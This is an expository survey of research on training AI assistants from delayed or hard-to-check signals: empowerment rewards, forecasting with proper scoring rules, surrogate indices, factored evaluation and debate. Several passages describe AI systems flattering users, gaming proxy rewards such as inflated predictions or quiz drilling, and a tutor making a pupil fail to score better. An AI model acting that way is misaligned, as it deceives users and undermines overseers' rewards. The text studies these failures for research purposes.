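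The mathematical link to empowerment is loose. The information that the programmer's next token carries about the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token, so predictable text must have low empowerment. But text that is hard to predict can also have low empowerment. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program. The training also never measures whether the programmer has more influence after receiving help. The same rule could be reached without the concept of empowerment, by telling the assistant to stop when unsure.

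The rule does seem to work. In simulations on 554 competitive programming problems, a second language model played the programmer. With Gemma-3-27B in that role and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, against 7.0% for the best of the other training methods and length limits. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. The lead was smallest with Qwen3-8B as the assistant, at 21.8% to 19.8%, which is within the margin of error. None of the comparisons had the simulated programmer work alone, so they don't show whether having an assistant helped.

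Acceptance rate was a poor guide to success. The larger Llama programmer accepted 53.7% of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens, but only 31.7% from the trained one. Yet it solved nearly twice as many problems with the trained assistant, so a reward based on acceptance would have favored the untrained one.

### Eighteen programmers

The human study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and participants didn't know which was which. One assistant was trained with the new method, with η = 4, and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens.

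Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would rather use the trained assistant (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. They also later deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained assistant, about 10 characters per suggestion compared with 13.

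The trained assistant also interrupted less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the other made 333, averaging 82 characters. People may have preferred it because they liked fewer, shorter suggestions, and the study can't separate that from any effect of choosing the right places to stop. Ellis and colleagues report no measure of how well participants understood their programs or could code afterwards. Their main result is still a preference, although empowerment was supposed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary.

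### Influence over the wrong things

Work from 2026 has challenged the theory more than the experiments. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives her a board of seven switches. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so she can produce 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches but lets her reach any one of the goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore gives her the switches and blocks her goals.

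Effective empowerment does better here if the woman in the corridor ignores the switches, because it doesn't count influence she never uses. But it still relies on mutual information, which doesn't measure whether she gets the outcome she intended. If someone secretly swaps the rooms behind the two doors, she still has 1.58 bits, although each door now takes her to the wrong room.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does depend on intentions. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate C_g, the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

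log₂ Σ C_g²

where the sum runs over all the goals. The exponent can be any number above 1, and they suggest 2.

This also deals with the objection that more options can lead to worse choices. Suppose the LASIK patient picks the option she wants from k options with probability e²/(e² + k − 1). With six options, she succeeds about 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 30, she succeeds about 20% of the time and has 0.31 bits. Ordinary empowerment rises from 2.6 to 4.9 bits because it doesn't account for her mistakes. By the measure that does, an assistant that gives her 30 considerations may leave her less able to choose than one that gives her six.

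Designers have to supply a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, although empowerment was meant to avoid the need for much of this. Heitzig and Potham also concede that their system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach more goals. They suggest penalizing the system for the gap between what people believe and what its own model predicts. They haven't tested the proposal on people.

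An assistant rewarded for keeping a user's options open can get in the way when the user wants to give some up. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday. They don't want an assistant to obstruct such choices, but they offer no rule that prevents it. Surgery raises the same problem, because a patient who postpones it can still choose whether to have it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the system may ask her to confirm an irreversible choice, but it eventually complies, because otherwise she could never reach goals that require one.

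### Other people in the room

Influence is often scarce, so giving more to one person can take it from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to 400 randomly generated grids and trained assistants to empower only the user. In 27–56% of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander was less empowered than with an assistant that acted at random. In some, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal itself.

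Assistants that inferred the user's goal harmed the bystander more often, in 49–96% of the grids. The worst case was an assistant that could freeze the bystander and did so whenever he got in the way. Training an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the grids where he had been harmed, but the user then reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues point out that the theory does not determine how much weight each person should get.

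### From code to reasoning

Moving a block out of a user's way is easy to recognise as help, but in a conversation, giving the user more influence over the text can be the opposite of help. Suppose the LASIK patient is equally likely to say that she expects halos or that she doesn't, and count only the assistant's reply as the outcome. She has one bit of influence over the reply if the assistant agrees with whatever she says, and none if it tells her the true rate either way. Rewarding her influence would therefore favour the flattering assistant, even if no one rated the replies.

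Putting her beliefs into the state wouldn't fix this, because mutual information rewards beliefs that depend on her actions, whether or not they are true. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, instead defines disempowerment partly by how inaccurate people's beliefs about reality are. That definition would classify the flatterer as disempowering, but applying it requires knowing what is true.

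These measures usually count what the user can do with the assistant present, so they can miss whether the user's own skill is improving. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might at any time start acting at random, or even against the user. This would give the system an incentive to leave the user able to manage without it, but no one has yet trained a tutor this way.

The code-completion rule would probably suit an expert better than a beginner. An expert gains nothing from typing another loop, but a beginner may need the practice, and the rule has the assistant write the loop because loops are predictable to a language model. Teaching depends on which steps the pupil can already do, and finding that out requires testing her, as tutors trained on learning gain do with simulated students.

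## Careful judgements, forecasts and other labels that arrive late

An AI tutor's developers can use a short test to find out within minutes whether a pupil can do a step. Other useful labels take hours of human work or don't exist until months after the AI has helped. Developers can sometimes still train on these labels by predicting them from earlier evidence, or by choosing questions whose outcomes will soon be known.

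### Predicting careful judgements from quick ones

A student looking for a good video lecture would value the opinion of someone who had spent five hours checking it against its sources. Collecting millions of such opinions is impractical, so recommender systems learn from clicks and likes, which take seconds. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected some slow judgements and many fast ones, and trained models to predict the slow ones. Ought, which ran the project with researchers at Oxford, describes it in *Predicting Slow Judgments* as a simplified test of "distillation", which means training a fast system to predict human judgements that took much more work. Ought was also exploring how to split hard judgements into small parts that different people could handle.

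The researchers built two tasks in which a few minutes of thought should help. In both, people gave the probability that a statement was true. The Fermi task used statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg", which people judged by rough estimation without looking anything up. The political task used claims by US politicians and journalists. People could search the web for this task, and verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact served as the correct answers.

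On each Fermi question, people had 15 seconds to make a fast judgement, another 60 to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 to reach a slow one. The political task allowed 30, 90 and 360 seconds for the same stages. People therefore had about four minutes in total to reach a slow judgement on a Fermi question and eight on a political one, and they could stop early. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements, about 70% of them on Fermi questions. Most participants were volunteers, because the researchers couldn't find a way to pay people that discouraged both looking up the answers and typing 50% every time.

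The models had to minimise

loss = (1/|T|) · Σ [ h(q, u) − ĥ(q, u) ]²

where T is the set of test cases, h(q, u) is the slow judgement that user u gave on question q, and ĥ(q, u) is the model's prediction of it. If someone says 80% after four minutes and the model predicted 60%, the loss is 0.04, whether or not the statement is true.

The researchers hid most of the slow judgements during training to simulate a shortage. "Light" masking kept the slow judgement in 10% of cases and "heavy" masking kept it in 3%. They also hid most of the fast judgements that people in the test set had made on the same questions, so the models usually had to work from other people's answers. The table gives the mean squared error for the main methods.

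| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 10% | Fermi, 3% | Political, all | Political, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation (finds patterns across people and questions) | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network version of the same idea | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
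| Told the truth, predicts that people give it with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Told the truth, predicts people's average answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always predicts 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

On Fermi questions, the regression with only 3% of the slow labels kept 60% of its advantage over always guessing 50%. This is limited support for relying on quick labels, because the regression ignores who is answering and what the question says. It pools the answers that people have already given to a question, so it can't be used on a new one.

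The model that had every right answer and predicted that people would give it with certainty did much worse than one that always predicted 50%. People are often unsure or wrong after four minutes of thought, and a system trained on their careful judgements will learn to reproduce their mistakes too.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor testbed. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, so differences in skill were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may have been equally good. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. The answers carried little information, since almost everyone was nearly certain about many of the questions, and many others got noncommittal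 answers of 50–55%. Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that need more research, more answers per person, and richer responses such as written reviews. They had started a task of that kind, asking researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

The language models tried in 2018 overfitted the small dataset. Current models would have no trouble reading the questions, but using them wouldn't make the slow judgements slower or the participants more distinct. A more recent experiment shows another difficulty with using careful human judgement as a target. The forecasting platform Metaculus tuned a prompt to bring GPT-4.1's forecasts as close as possible to those of its human community. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the tuned prompt matched the community better than the original did, but on about 350 live questions it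 scored 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. Metaculus doesn't know why. One possibility it suggests is that the community's forecasts may have been out of date.

### Scoring a forecast so that honesty pays

Forecasting needs no expert judge, because events supply the answer. Developers still have to decide how to score a probability against a yes or a no. Most use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

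Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a student thinks she has a 70% chance of passing an exam. If she reports 70%, she will score 0.09 if she passes and 0.49 if she fails, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 80% she expects 0.22, and if she reports 100% she expects 0.30. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects

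q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p = q. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, as here, only the honest report has the best expected score.

Many natural rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the student's expected penalty would be 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the standard reward for training reasoning models as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a hesitant right answer earns the same reward as a certain one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this reward will produce overconfident models. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), adding a Brier term to it has improved both accuracy and calibration. Events that a well-calibrated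 forecaster rates at 70%, for example, happen about 70% of the time.

The proof assumes that q is fixed, which is reasonable for an election forecast but less so when a tutor forecasts its own pupil's exam result. If she has an even chance of passing, the tutor's expected score can't be better than 0.25. If the tutor discourages her until she has a 95% chance of failing, an honest forecast has an expected score of about 0.05. A proper score discourages dishonest reports, but it also rewards a system that can influence people for making them more predictable.

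### Training on questions that events have answered

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. They trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes.

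The usual learning rule, the standard version of GRPO, caused trouble because it divides each attempt's credit (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model makes two forecasts, 5% and 15%. The 5% forecast gets a credit of +0.01 if the event doesn't happen and −0.09 if it does. Over ten such events, it gains 0.01 nine times and loses 0.09 once, which cancels out, as it should when both forecasts are equally far from the true 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these credits into +1 and −1. The 5% forecast then gains 1 nine times and loses 1 only once, so training pushes the model towards 0%.

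*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. With large groups, the model learns to report each outcome's true probability divided by the spread of the model's scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the reported probabilities sum to 1. With the spreads in this example, the model reports a 10% probability as about 1%. Other spreads can flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

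Turtel and colleagues saw the overconfidence in practice. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% did, but the model began to mix Chinese into its English and to write gibberish. Penalties for such text reduced both problems. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions for models also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

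| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Average of seven runs with a related method (ReMax) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A small model did better than o1, a much larger and leading model at the time, but the market did far better than both.

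One obstacle is that a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 80%. The first forecaster's expected score is better by 0.01, but on any one question either the second scores better by 0.05 or the first scores better by 0.15. About 340 independent questions are needed before the first forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error. A model can also earn a high reward for bad reasoning that happened to favour the right outcome, and according to the survey, training on single outcomes can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

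Ye and colleagues get more from each event by having the model forecast it on several dates before it resolves. The model also searches for its own evidence in an archive that contains only articles from before the forecast date. Their 1,028 training events supplied 3,965 forecasting tasks. On new events, the share of correct top answers rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (Their questions can have many possible outcomes and the score adds up the errors on all of them, so even odds on everything would score 0.771.)

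A forecaster's shortfall can be divided into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it found. Training reduced both. In one version the model also kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next, but each forecast's reward depended only on that forecast, so a note that helped a month later got no credit.

All of these questions had resolved before training began. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead describes training on open questions, with rewards that arrive after the events happen. Its model trained for eight consecutive days, which is possible only with questions that resolve quickly.

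### When the answer leaks

Predicting a past event doesn't test a model's forecasting if the model has access to the result. The result may be in its training data, or in a news article that was edited after its listed date. The choice of questions can also give away answers. If researchers in June take every resolved question of the form "Will X happen by December?", most of the answers will be yes, because questions whose answer is no stay open until December. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions due to close before they built the dataset, and used another model to remove any that included news from after the forecast date.

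Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore an outcome and models whose training data didn't include it. Forethought suggested training on data in chronological order, which would produce a series of models, each trained only on data up to a certain date. It isn't clear whether this would make the models less capable.

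Live questions avoid the problem. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts.

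Another criticism matters more when such scores are used as a reward. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, and *The copier line* found that none of the forecasters it tested reliably beat that price. A system could therefore score well by repeating the price, which its user can already see.

### Do forecasting assistants help people forecast?

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the closing value of a stock index. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, given instructions based on the habits of superforecasters. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had an older, weaker model that didn't give forecasts.

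Average error, in standardised units, was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. Both assistants reduced error, by 24% and 28%, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Yet when the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the biased one was worse on all six questions, with errors of 13% to 471%, compared with 4% to 55% for the good one. Judging the assistants by their own forecasts would have suggested a large difference in their value to users, but the main analysis found none.

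A question about Bitcoin's computing power accounts for much of this. With that question excluded, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, but the researchers ran that comparison after seeing the data. Six questions are too few for a firm conclusion, even with many participants. The control group also had a chatbot, so the study doesn't compare having an assistant with having none, and the researchers didn't test whether participants forecast better on their own afterwards.

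Average effects may also hide opposite effects. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, gave small teams ten Polymarket questions each, with or without a language model, then sorted the people who had a model by how they used it. Results are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% would score 25.

| Forecasters | Number | Score |
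|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Overall, the people with AI averaged about 13.6, barely better than the people without it. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than a coin toss, perhaps because the model's agreement made them more certain of a wrong answer. But there were only nine of them, Ming classified people after the fact, and teammates influenced one another, so the study can't show that how people used the AI caused the difference.

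A separate group used a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Users rated it 1 to 2 out of 10. The people who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI, but 30% of the group reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21% in the main study. Ming didn't measure whether users learned anything from the model, but a developer relying on ratings would have rejected it either way.

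If many people consult the same assistant, they may make the same mistakes, and averaging their forecasts will no longer cancel those mistakes out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises this concern about private use of a single authoritative source. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for a loss of diversity and found no consistent evidence of one.

### Questions that resolve too late

Developers can't train an AI on the outcome of a question that resolves in 2060, so Forethought expects them to rely on human feedback for anything more than a year away. It proposes using questions that resolve within 1 to 12 months to decide what feedback to give. Researchers would test which kinds of argument and which ways of working with an AI lead people to accurate forecasts. A red team would also try to mislead people subtly, to find out whether anyone notices. Forethought wants lessons that people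 can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly", because an opaque trick that works over six months might fail over thirty years.

Early results may not help us decide whose forecasts about the distant future to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These results therefore give no reason to prefer one group's long-range forecasts.

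Forecasts that inform a personal decision may also never resolve, depending on what the person decides. For example, "Will this patient see halos a year after surgery?" resolves only if she has the surgery.

### The surrogate index

Economists face a similar delay when they evaluate a job training scheme by its effect on people's careers. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a prediction of the late outcome:

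μ(S, X) = E[ Y | S, X ]

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, X is what researchers knew about the person beforehand, and E means the average. Researchers estimate μ from earlier people whose late outcomes they already have. In a new experiment they compute it for each participant and compare the groups:

estimated effect = average μ with the aid − average μ without it

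Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate a California training programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than with the nine-year data.

Suppose a school wants to know in February whether a study aid will raise marks in June. It has each pupil's score on a quiz out of 10 and the hours a week that she practises alone. Among past pupils, the average June mark was

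30 + 4 × quiz score + 2 × hours of practice

Pupils without the aid average 6 on the quiz and practise for 3 hours, so their index is 60. Pupils with the aid average 7.5 and also practise for 3 hours, so their index is 66. The estimated effect of the aid is therefore 6 marks, and this estimate is available four months early. A developer could use each pupil's index as a reward.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, whether a pupil gets the aid must be unrelated to how well she would have done anyway, which random assignment ensures. Second, once we know the early measurements and the pupil's background, knowing whether she got the aid must not help us predict her June marks, a condition called surrogacy. Third, the link between early measurements and June marks must be the same for new pupils as for past ones.

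Suppose the aid drills pupils in the kind of question on the quiz. Their average quiz score rises to 9 and their index to 72, but they understand no more than before and still average 60 in June. Surrogacy has failed, because an aided pupil with a 9 will do worse in June than an unaided pupil with a 9. If the aided pupils also cut their own practice from 3 hours to 1, the index falls only to 68, while their June marks may drop below 60. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where an intervention improves the early measure but worsens the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a product change that raises engagement in the short term but drives users away in the long term.

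The index can mislead even if the aid works as intended. Motivated pupils tend to do well in both February and June, so some of the 4 marks per quiz point may reflect motivation, which a better quiz score doesn't increase. If motivation accounts for half of those marks, the aid's real effect is 3 marks, not 6.

Despite these risks, the method often beats cruder substitutes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers wanted to choose customers for an intervention to raise revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month figures. Choosing customers by raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found the index reliable enough at Netflix that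 the benefit of running more, shorter experiments probably outweighs the greater accuracy of waiting. Some companies use a much simpler "autosurrogate". *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines this as the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, used to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric. A school that did this would assume that some fixed share of every quiz gain lasts until June.

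These companies used the index to choose among changes that people had designed. Training a system to maximise the index is riskier because of Goodhart's law: the system may learn to drill students on the quiz, which is easier than teaching them the subject. Developers would have to keep collecting real June marks and refit the index whenever the aid changed.

### The pull of frequent signals

Few developers of general assistants collect late labels comparable to June marks. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is why assistants learn to please the people who consult them about relationships and hard decisions. The outcomes that matter, such as less regret or progress towards a goal, arrive late and are hard to observe, so training uses engagement or perceived helpfulness instead and "gravitates toward whatever signal is dense and available".

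Some arithmetic makes the claim plausible. If every conversation yields 20 automatic scores, and one user in 20 answers a survey a month later, the developer has 400 immediate scores for each late one. The late scores are also noisier, because other events in the user's life that month affect them. But this argument isn't experimental evidence, and the forecasting results show that the drift isn't inevitable. Models learn from late, noisy outcomes when developers have thousands of them on record, though hardly anyone keeps such records for personal advice.

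Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even though no rating of a single turn would penalise it. They suggest training a second model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out and using its predictions as rewards along the way, in effect a surrogate index for conversations.

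Whether the system can gain by inflating the predictions depends on how developers use them. In potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999, the reward for each reply is the change in the predicted outcome, and the real outcome still counts at the end. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.4, rises to 0.6 after one reply and falls to 0.5 after the next, and the conversation eventually turns out well, which counts as 1. The rewards are +0.2, −0.1 and finally 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. They add up to 0.6, the real outcome minus the starting prediction, so the system gains nothing overall by inflating the predictions in between. If the real outcome never arrives and the last prediction takes its place, the system can increase its reward by doing anything that makes that prediction too high. The position paper acknowledges that shaping helps with credit assignment but that someone still has to specify the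 objective.

Anderson and colleagues would collect real outcomes through voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, in a mode that users can choose for long-term benefit. They accept that this data will be noisy and sensitive, but argue that engagement also shapes people's lives and nobody audits it. Developers who want a label sooner can have a model simulate the consequences, but the label will then be only as accurate as the simulation.

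Follow-ups can also do harm. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers a health app that sends people nudges and has to ask how they are feeling to time the nudges well. Frequent questions are a burden and can make people stop responding to the nudges, so the paper treats each survey as an action with its own delayed harms and lets the system learn when asking is worth it. The system could eventually stop asking if it only needed to learn which nudges work on average, but it may never be able to stop because people's moods and commitment keep changing.

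## Experiments on helping a person judge answers they cannot check

When the outcome of a question will never be known, developers have to train on someone's judgment of the answer instead. A patient's judgment of advice about laser eye surgery makes a poor reward because she knows less than her adviser. Several research groups have asked whether the right help could make a non-expert's judgment accurate enough to train on.

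### Splitting a hard verdict into easy ones

Ought's method, factored evaluation, begins with a question that the judge can't answer and two experts who disagree. Asked about LASIK, one expert says that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and the other says that the surgery pays for itself within ten years. The judge can't tell who is right, so she asks an easier question, such as which factors she should consider. If she can't assess those answers either, she asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. She can read the posts and pick the expert whose answer matches them. She uses that answer to choose between the experts' lists of factors to consider, then uses the better list to choose between their original answers.

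In the full scheme, a different judge handles each sub-question, so nobody has to follow the whole argument. The experts' only reward is being chosen by the judge. If judges usually decide the sub-questions correctly, an expert has little to gain from giving a false answer to a higher-level question, because a follow-up question would expose it.

Ought first had people split up the work of producing an answer. In 2019 it switched to splitting up the work of evaluating answers, partly because checking is often easier than doing, as with a finished Sudoku. It also wanted something that could be used to train a machine. A choice between two answers defines which is better, while a demonstration gives a system something to imitate without defining how much worse an imperfect imitation is.

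### Hidden texts and film reviews

People played every role in Ought's tests of this method, and Ought hid a text from the judge so that she would know less than the experts. For example, she might have to say what a critic thought of an album without reading the review. She could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Both experts had read the whole review, but one of them was dishonest and tried to get a plausible wrong answer accepted. Neither could fake a quotation, so quotations served as the ground truth.

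After some months Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown the method to be reliable. One game ran for more than two months without a verdict, although 22 people had worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions. Ought had expected players to discover good lines of questioning as they tried to win, but many of their strategies suited only the game's rules or the habits of music reviewers. To keep games short, Ought later had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

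Bigger trees also give mistakes more chances to affect the verdict. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time and a verdict depends on all 42 sub-questions. If the errors are independent, all 42 judgments are right only about 12% of the time. Giving each sub-question to three judges and taking the majority raises that to about 74%. Ought also concluded that several people should do each piece of work. However, voting helps less when judges tend to make the same mistakes.

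Ought (2020) then ran a smaller experiment, in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backed the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, given the evidence for it. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

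| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the evidence helped. The study can't show that the two-level version beats the simpler one, because their scores differ by only a handful of claims. Ought also chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results. The 69% comes from accepting a step only if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it more than 23%. When Ought instead required at least 75% from the median judge, accuracy on the same judgements fell to 55%.

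For training, the gap between the rewards for true and false claims matters more than accuracy. With the best pass mark, true claims would be rewarded 42% of the time and false ones 4%. With the median rule, which sounds stricter, true claims would be rewarded 25% of the time and false ones 16%. A system could still learn from either reward, since honesty is rewarded more on average. But it would also learn whatever else gets claims accepted, and these judges were easy to persuade. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false.

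### Reasoning that does not split

The splitting itself caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The review calls them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which on their own sound like descriptions of teenagers. The critic meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. A reader of the whole review would see this at once, but the evidence is spread over as many as 5,000 characters, and no 200-character quotation is enough to correct the first impression.

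True claims could also be hard to support with extracts. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever calling it that, or make clear that a film is good without a single sentence of praise. Judges who see only extracts will find the case for such claims weak. In other trees, the sub-claims sounded relevant but never established the main point. The second expert couldn't point this out, because no quotation could show that something was missing.

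Ought hoped that larger trees, and rebuttals in the expert's own words, would fix much of this, but it hadn't tried either. Defenders of the general idea add that a person who thinks about a problem for a year also works through it one sub-question at a time. She does, but she remembers what she has learned and reads the next piece of evidence differently because of it, while separate judges have only what others pass on to them. For LASIK, the complication rate is easy to assess separately, but how a patient feels about her glasses, her job and her fear of surgery may not be.

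### Debate

Owain Evans, who worked on the film-review study, presented it as a way to learn whether related schemes such as debate could work. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate. Two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a judge, who usually hears the whole exchange before choosing. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, so each copy can raise its reward by exposing the other's mistakes.

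Adding a list of numbers shows why debate could work. Two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The lying debater has to state a total for each half of the list, and at least one of those must be wrong if they add up to the false total. The honest debater picks a half whose total is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds, the liar is defending a false value for a single number, which the judge looks up. The judge never has to add more than two numbers at a time. The argument depends on the question splitting cleanly into parts and on the honest debater being able to find the error in every round.

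In the first large tests, people debated the meaning of short stories that the judge hadn't read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had neither the text nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive, such as by picking the best of several drafts of each argument, made judges more accurate. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness instead reduced the advantage of arguing for the right answer.

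These judges lacked a text that the debaters had, which is an unusually simple kind of ignorance. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also gave model judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from them. The judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently better than when they answered alone. A LASIK patient is more like the judges who had nothing hidden from them, since she can read the same papers as the surgeon but may not be able to assess them.

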